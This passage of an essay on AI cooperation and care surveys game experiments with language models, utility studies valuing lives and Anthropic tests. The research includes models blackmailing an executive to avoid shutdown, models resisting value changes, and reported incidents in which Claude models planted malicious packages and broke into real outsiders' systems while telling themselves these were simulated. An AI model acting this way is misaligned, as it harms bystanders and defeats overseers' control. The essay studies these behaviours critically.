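where $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ is the multiplier. In the example, each token in the pool returns 0.4 to each of the four players, a rate that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also uses, following an experiment with people. Contributing a token therefore loses the giver 0.6 and gains the other three 1.2 between them.

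Those two numbers don't depend on what the other players do, so a selfish player does best in a single round by contributing nothing, even if they predict the others perfectly. A player who gives weight $\lambda$ to the others' total payoff and $1-\lambda$ to their own, as in Albarracin and colleagues' games, contributes when $1.2\lambda > 0.6(1-\lambda)$, or when $\lambda$ is above one third.

### Models that think longer and give less

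Akata and colleagues first published their study in 2023, and a later version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had GPT-4 and two earlier models play more than 1,200 games of ten rounds each, then looked closely at two of the games.

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, one scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. To find out whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the partner, Akata and colleagues told it in advance exactly what the partner would do. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in the third round.

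In the second game, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. People usually take turns. GPT-4 failed to do this, even when its partner did, until the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own. Better prediction helped the players coordinate because both wanted to end up in the same place, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the partner's plans helped GPT-4 exploit that partner.

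Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, then asked whether reasoning makes models more cooperative. They used a single-round public goods game with four players, 100 points each and a pool that doubles. A player could contribute all the points or none. They ran each model 100 times and compared models that answer at once with related models that reason first:

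| Developer | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96% (GPT-4o) | 20% (o1) |
| Google | 100% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2% (Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23% (V3) | 0% (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93% (same model, extended thinking) |

When GPT-4o was made to reason in fifteen steps, its rate of contributing fell from 96% to 33%. This is a cleaner test of reasoning than comparing different models, because the model stays the same. When groups of four played ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

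Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous, while the techniques for reasoning descend partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. That is speculative. A simpler explanation is that a model contributing out of habit may stop once it works out that giving 100 points leaves it 50 points worse off. But the same calculation shows that the other players gain 150 points in total. A model that gave their gains even a third as much weight as its own could still contribute, so the drop suggests that GPT-4o's generosity didn't rest on much concern for the other players' points.

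In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar but less consistent pattern over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. The copies could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people in a similar experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. But three versions of another reasoning model, o3-mini, averaged between 9 and 13 tokens. The researchers could afford only one run of the version that reasoned longest.

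The models that did cooperate sustained cooperation differently from people. The human players punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. One of o1-mini's explanations for contributing nothing included the point that its group had no way to enforce cooperation.

### The results of 2026

Later experiments don't support a simple rule that better reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models' skill at games of strategy and coordination varied fairly little, but their rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash models. The company that trained a model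 was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or whether it reasoned.

If strategic skill produced cooperation, or destroyed it, models with similar skill shouldn't differ this much. The pattern fits the view that $\lambda$, or whatever plays the same role in a language model, depends on choices that developers make in training. The individual scores are less reliable, because Affonso ran the frontier models only once in each condition and reported more trials for one of the two experiments than for both together.

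De Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o in the same game, while Claude's rate stayed at about 57% across generations. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one that exploited them. The older models cooperated more with partners whose faces showed friendly emotions, but these expressions had no significant overall effect across the newer models, perhaps because they relied on what the partner did.

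The models also played the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The newer models always did, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. Confusion about the payoffs may therefore explain some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes those choices poor evidence of either kindness or selfishness.

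Remembering more about a partner doesn't reliably make models cooperate more either. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in both conditions.

The last round of a game is especially informative, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine, but never in round ten. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against a generous partner in the last round, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated, though defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, which conflicts with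 Affonso's result and suggests that small differences in the set-up matter.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a bleaker result in *CoopEval*, which tested six recent models. In one-round dilemmas, all six always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. But the instructions gave them selfish goals, so this is better evidence that models can find the selfish answer than that they would choose it unprompted.

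Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to know what would make selfish models cooperate. Contracts were among the most effective methods. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They sign a contract that makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. A lone defector now ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each still gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

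Letting a trusted third party make the moves also worked well. Repeating the game worked much less well when partners kept changing. A contract helps people only if somebody can enforce it against the AI, and the same is true of Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights.

### Reciting the textbook

Language models have learned from many of the thousands of textbooks, articles and blog posts that discuss the prisoner's dilemma. A model that answers "defect" may only be giving the answer that usually follows such a question, like a student in an economics exam whose answer doesn't show how she treats her flatmates.

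Researchers try to avoid this in several ways. Akata and colleagues called the two options F and J, and Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that a game would be repeated. De Melo and colleagues presented the dilemma as a choice between a green project and a blue one, but the newer models still recognised the dilemma and named tit for tat in their explanations. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues turned their game into a story, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved much as before. This makes it less likely that the models were reacting only to familiar wording, but a model can also recognise a familiar game in a new story.

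Imitation could explain why models differ so much. Textbooks contain both the proof that defecting is the best move and Axelrod's case for cooperation, and a company's training may determine which one its model repeats. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that the instructions in the prompt also heavily influence how a model plays, and that describing defection as a great strategy would probably bias the results.

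The points also have no obvious value to a model, so its choice to keep them or give them up reveals less than a hungry person's choice to keep or give up food. The models' explanations can't establish why they chose as they did, because a model may choose on some other basis and give a plausible reason afterward. But even mere imitation would matter to anyone dealing with these systems, since an AI agent that only imitates textbook negotiation can still cheat its partner.

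### Raising an AI among others

Developers mostly train language models on text and on conversations with one user at a time. Humans learned to deal with others by living among them, and some researchers think AIs should learn the same way.

Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, now runs Softmax, a company that works on this idea. He makes his case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* Shear thinks a superintelligent tool would be dangerous even if it obeyed, because people's wishes aren't wise enough for that much power. A being that cared about people could refuse a terrible request. He compares such care to the bonds in a family, which last only because its members keep renewing them.

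Shear thinks today's AIs have a poor theory of mind. In his view, they misjudge what others want and how others will interpret their behaviour, and they fail to foresee how an action might change their own goals. Softmax plans to train agents in large simulations where they cooperate and compete with other AIs, form teams, leave them and change the rules. Shear compares this to the pre-training of language models, because an AI would first learn from every sort of social situation and then adapt to the ones it will face.

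Shear hopes to start with an animal's level of care, like a dog's for the dogs and people in its pack, and doesn't know whether an AI can reach a person's level. In the same conversation, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AIs need to be beings. He thinks even a superintelligence could remain a tool that extends what people can do.

Shear said that Softmax had made interesting progress. But the training he describes rewards agents for handling social situations well, so it most directly teaches social skill. That skill would lead to care only if something like premise 3 of the social-cognition argument were true of these agents.

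Older experiments give a mixed picture of what such training produces. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of simple agents in two games. In the first, the agents gathered apples and could zap each other out of the game for a while. They zapped each other more when apples were scarce and when their networks were larger. In the second, the agents hunted as wolves, and both scored more if they were close together when one caught the prey. Agents with larger networks hunted together more. Greater ability helped the agents do whatever the game rewarded, which was fighting in the first game and teamwork in the second.

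AIs trained together might also learn to cooperate only with each other. Economists have found that pricing programs which learn in the same market can cooperate without communicating, keeping prices above the competitive level so that customers pay more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. If advanced AIs' cooperation depended on similarity, they would favour other AIs over people.

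### A world whose inhabitants respond

Leibo also co-wrote *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the usual way of training AI works against cooperation. Solipsism is the idea that only one's own mind exists. The paper applies the word to AIs that developers train as if the rest of the world would never react to them.

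They distinguish a fixed environment from one whose inhabitants respond. Write $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the chance that taking action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. An agent's policy $\pi$ is its whole way of choosing actions. In a fixed environment, $P$ stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts. A collection of old exam questions is like this, because the questions don't change when a model learns to answer them. Once an AI acts among people, companies and other AIs, they notice its policy and adjust, so the chances become

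$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \ne P(s' \mid s,a)$$

Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI systems that book restaurants in San Francisco in 2027. Each learns that it can get its users more tables by making extra bookings and cancelling them later. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise in response to demand that doesn't exist. By the end of the evening, every system has done what its training rewarded, but restaurants that are officially full have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. The more an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

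Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This is different from kindness and can include competition. An AI that is unlikely to cooperate in this sense needn't be hostile or indifferent to people. It could want exactly what its makers asked for and still help bring about a result that nobody wants.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly intelligent AI couldn't avoid the problem by predicting how everyone will respond. A powerful new AI creates situations for which no past data exist, and people change their behaviour once they know something is predicting it. The number of possible combinations of responses also grows too quickly to calculate. They add that even a correct prediction wouldn't give the AI the right to decide for everyone, because people in an open society must be able to challenge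 decisions that affect them.

These are good reasons for a company to test an AI among people and programs that adapt to it. They apply less well to a superintelligence with far more power than anyone else. People can respond only in the ways left open to them, and a strong enough AI could close off most of those, making a world full of people much more like a fixed environment. A farmer with a high enough fence doesn't need to predict how the cows will adapt to it. The right to challenge a decision also restrains an AI only if the AI respects that right or somebody can enforce it.

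### Partners who can't push back

The main objection to raising AIs among other agents is that they may learn to cooperate only with those who can punish them for not cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues make part of this objection themselves. They respond to the suggestion that competition will make AIs cooperative without special effort by saying that it does so only under the conditions that sustain cooperation in repeated games, such as being able to recognise and punish cheats.

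An agent might learn to cooperate only with partners who can retaliate. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each partner, for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some partners retaliate forever after a single defection, while others are helpless and always cooperate. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 30 with either kind. If it always defects, it earns 14 from a partner who retaliates and 50 from a helpless one.

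Let $q$ be the share of partners who can retaliate. If the agent can't tell the two kinds apart, always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when

$$30 \ge 14q + 50(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q \ge \tfrac{5}{9}$$

If at least about 56% of its partners can retaliate, an agent that can't tell which ones can has reason to treat them all well, and this protects the helpless. An agent that can tell them apart will cooperate with those who can retaliate and defect against the helpless. If 80% of partners can retaliate, this raises its average payoff from 30 to 34. Greater social understanding makes this agent treat the helpless worse, because it learns whom it can safely exploit.

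Shear could reply that care may outlast the conditions that produced it. Human sympathy has done so, if Trivers was right about its origin. Claude's behaviour in the last round shows that an AI can also keep cooperating when no partner can punish it. But Claude got that tendency from human text and Anthropic's training, and only a few points were at stake in the experiments. An AI that keeps learning from rewards could also change its behaviour quickly once its partners could no longer punish it.

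Developers could put helpless partners into the simulation and reward agents for treating them well. That might work better than hoping a habit learned among equals will extend to the weak. The developers would then have built a social drive, as Byrnes proposes, and would face his problem of making it respond to what is actually good for someone.

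## From 2025: how AI models weigh human interests

A language model that keeps its points in a cooperation game hurts nobody. Since 2025, researchers have tested more directly whether models give any weight to people's interests. Some ask models to choose between human lives and other things. Others give a model a task and see what it does when harming someone would help it complete the task.

### What a life is worth to GPT-4o

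Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented the events in pairs to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer. One sample question offers a choice between saving a child from terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. The model may answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because an undecided model often picks the same letter regardless of which event it stands for.

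They then turned the choices into a scale. They assumed that a model's value for any outcome varies randomly around an average, in a bell curve. Let $d$ be the gap between the averages of two outcomes, and $s^2$ the sum of their variances. The chance that the model picks the outcome with the higher average is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard function for turning a distance along a bell curve into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84% if $s$ is 1. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all of a model's choices. No set of values would fit well if the model chose in circles, preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled, and the scale predicted their choices better than it predicted those of small models. Mazeika and colleagues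 conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of them. The value of $N$ units of a good $X$ closely followed the curve $a_X \ln N + b_X$, on which every doubling adds the same amount. If two goods have the same $a$, then $N_Y$ units of one are worth $N_X$ units of the other when

$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christians for one atheist. It valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and other AIs' well-being above some people's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

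These rates may be less alarming than they sound. The number $a$ measures how much the model's preferences depend on the number of lives at stake. If the gap between $b_X$ and $b_Y$ is 1.15, the exchange rate is 10 when $a$ is 0.5 and 100 when $a$ is 0.25. A model with a low $a$ will therefore seem to value lives in different countries very differently, even if it only mildly prefers one country to another.

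Taken at face value, the answers also count against moral inconsequence. Models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and larger models were more averse to gaining power by force. A paperclip maximiser answering honestly would show neither preference. But larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. As in the story of Gandhi and the pill, this resistance would help preserve whatever regard they have for people, along with any preference for their own well-being.

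### Do the answers mean anything?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the answers depended on wording. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The values of the two GPT-4o models they tested hardly changed.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was about 2.5 times the lowest, and for a tenth of pairs it was more than 20 times. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing the death of one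 person from any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

A model writing a video script may be predicting what the person on camera would say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate such predictions from changes in the model's own preferences. Either way, no single exchange rate is reliable enough to quote as *the* value a model puts on a life, though the broad ranking is more trustworthy.

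Even a stable ranking might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of some nationality. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which was which. They preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging a model to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

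Equally good work doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since a human translator might also work equally well for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. It does show that a model can rank one group's lives above another's without working any harder to save them. But when models wrote for a cause that almost anyone would call harmful, their entry was better than one written for the same task with no cause attached only about 40% of the time. They may have disliked the harm, or their training against helping with such causes may have lowered the quality of their work.

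### A taste for machine prose

People can also lose out when a model makes a choice that doesn't seem to be about them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, and between scientific papers, based on descriptions written by people or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models mostly chose the items that a GPT model had described. Laurito and colleagues worry that AI agents making real economic decisions would discriminate against humans in general.

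*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the results and found no detectable extra preference for text from the same model, which suggests that the models all prefer a certain style rather than favouring their own kind. If so, a potter could probably escape the bias by letting a chatbot rewrite the description of her bowls, which would be odd if the models were discriminating against her for being human. But a potter who wrote her own description would still lose sales, even if no model gave her interests a low weight.

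When Cassel and colleagues labelled the agents in their tests by model, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent regard for agents from their own model family, while Grok 4.3 showed less for other Groks. Averaged over all the tests, the gap for any one model was at most 13 percentage points. The tests compared AIs only with other AIs, so the results don't show how the models would weigh people against AIs. Regard for other AIs could harm people if it led a model to cover for an agent it was supposed to monitor, though Cassel and colleagues say nobody has established that this happens in current models.

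### Blackmail at the office

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of how models treat people who obstruct them. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

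The models often wrote that what they were about to do was unethical and then did it. They had learned that blackmail is wrong, but in this situation that knowledge didn't outweigh whatever was driving them. This is consistent with Hume's view that reason alone doesn't motivate action.

The scenario was contrived, as critics said. Anthropic had put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side in a short series of emails and left the model few other ways to save itself. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. So the 96% figure is almost useless for estimating how often a model would blackmail a real person, and Anthropic had seen no such case in actual use.

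Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it said it was being tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were playing along with an obvious fiction, so it is harder to explain the result that way. However, the runs were sorted by the model's own statements, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

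Later models do much better on this test. The link blogger skybrian, in *Teaching Claude why*, quotes Anthropic as reporting that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other misconduct by recent models: sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower is a failure of obedience, but an AI could do it because it cared about the people a company was harming.

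### When the victims were real

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes how four Claude models broke into the systems of real outsiders. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

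Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages. To register an account, it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. In its first report on the incidents, in July 2026, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. By September it had concluded that the model was reasoning in a biased way. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real.

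Anthropic also replayed the incident up to certain points and questioned the model. At one of them, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Suppose that harming an outsider is $h$ times as bad as failing the exercise, and that the chance of doing so is $p$. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if

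$$p\,h < 1$$

If $p$ is 5%, anyone who thinks the harm is more than 20 times as bad as a missed flag should stop. Mythos 5 kept going and changed $p$. Byrnes had described people doing something similar when they escape another person's distress by convincing themselves that the person is fine. A little concern for people doesn't protect them if a mind can convince itself that no people are there.

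When researchers edited the record to contain stronger hints that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility far more often but attacked about as often as before. But when they inserted a line explicitly stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

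Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. It had found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and it downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. Researchers replayed this incident with various additions:

| Added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
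| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no difference, but a ban did. That looks more like obedience than concern for the company's users, who would lose their data in either case. A more charitable reading is that permission affects how much harm an attack does, and Opus 4.7 thought the company had most likely agreed to take part. But it also gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and it rarely considered checking.

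None of these models set out to hurt anyone, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. In that respect the incidents resemble Hawking's flooded anthill. But a completely indifferent agent that learned its target was real would have no reason to stop unless stopping served its task. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times after accidentally making its exercise impossible, but the command for giving up didn't work. The fourth model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, always quit within four turns of losing its original target when researchers let it do so without penalty. These models seem to have had some reluctance, whatever its source, but it was too weak to outweigh an unfinished task.

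Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The successors did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### What training can change

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training a model on situations like the blackmail test and rewarding it for behaving well improved its score on the test but not its conduct in separate audits.

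Training a model on the reasons for good behavior worked better than training it on good behavior alone. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with the ethical deliberation included cut it to 3%. The researchers also wrote conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. Although the AI itself is under threat in the test, 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

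This is encouraging for premise 4 of the social-cognition argument, which needs regard for people to carry over into situations outside the models' training. It gives less support to premise 3, because the models already understood people well enough to blackmail them, and it took further training designed for that purpose to improve their conduct.

The improvement also has limits. Opus 4.7 still deleted a stranger's account, even though it came out after Haiku 4.5 and belongs to the line of models that no longer blackmail anyone in the test.

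Further training may also weaken good conduct. In another project, Anthropic had AI agents devise training to correct alignment failures. The results were promising, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because of Christiano's concession about long training on tasks that penalise kindness.

### Concern, compliance and reward

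Suppose a model gives a retired man careful, honest advice about his savings. It may want him to be comfortable, it may be following a rule about honest advice that it learned in training, or it may expect a good mark from whatever grades its answers. Developers try to make all three lead to the same behaviour, and when they succeed, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one produced the advice.

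A simple case shows why. Let a model score each action by

$$V = c\,g + r\,m$$

where $g$ is how good the action is for the person, $m$ is the mark the model expects, and $c$ and $r$ are the weights it gives to each. If the grader always rewards exactly what is good for the person, then $m = g$ and $V = (c+r)\,g$. A model with all its weight on the person and a model with all its weight on the mark will then make identical choices, however long anyone watches them. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which $g$ and $m$ conflict. If an action is 1 better for the person and lowers the expected mark by 1, the model takes it only if $c$ is greater than $r$.

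Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to create such conflicts. They give the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. Moving the coin would create a conflict between the two. Creating one for a language model is harder, because the model has its own beliefs about what its graders want. The researchers changed those beliefs by training the model further on invented documents that described a grader that wanted one thing and users or developers who wanted another.

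They did this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. In the terms above, $r$ was growing relative to $c$. This was one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result. But it is a reason not to assume that a model whose behavior improves during training is coming to care more.

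A model that sided with its users would not prove its concern either, since it might just be doing what it thought its developers wanted. Cassel and colleagues found a hint of this when they asked models to build experiments that might distress another AI. The models added more protections for the subject if the user described the work as AI welfare research. The subject's situation was the same either way, so part of the models' apparent regard for it followed the user's interests.

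To tell whether a model cares about people or only follows rules, researchers need cases where following the rules would not be best for the person. Such cases are awkward to test. A model that breaks a rule for someone's sake may be showing concern, but developers have good reason to train it not to, because a model that overrides instructions whenever it thinks it knows best is dangerous. The more thoroughly they succeed, the less researchers can learn from the model's behaviour about what it cares about.

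Some tests avoid this difficulty. Researchers could keep the rules and the expected score fixed and change only what is good for the person. For example, they could tell a model that a grieving user finds condolences unbearable. A model that consoles people out of habit will console her anyway, unless it has also learned to do as users ask. Researchers could also block the usual way of helping and see whether the model looks for another. A model that had learned only to produce a certain kind of answer would have no reason to look. This test would also be a useful check on self-other overlap training, which reduced deception without showing that the models cared about the people they were deceiving.

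Asking the model is less reliable. Mythos 5 admitted in 13% of its answers that it might be doing real harm, and in 27% when researchers told it that no operator would read the answers. Tools that examine a model's internal activity may eventually be more reliable. Anthropic used one that translates this activity into sentences, and in 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 wrote about a simulation, the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up. To detect concern for someone with these tools, researchers would have to identify the activity that represents how well that person is doing, alter it, and check that the model's choices changed to match. They would also have to rule out that the model tracked the person's welfare only to predict its own grade.

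Hume's case, in which people can neither reward nor punish the AI, matters most for a superintelligence. Researchers can't give a model that much power to see what it does. But they might be able to make it believe it has that power, using invented documents like those of Højmark and colleagues, and then see whether it still leaves people anything they want to keep.
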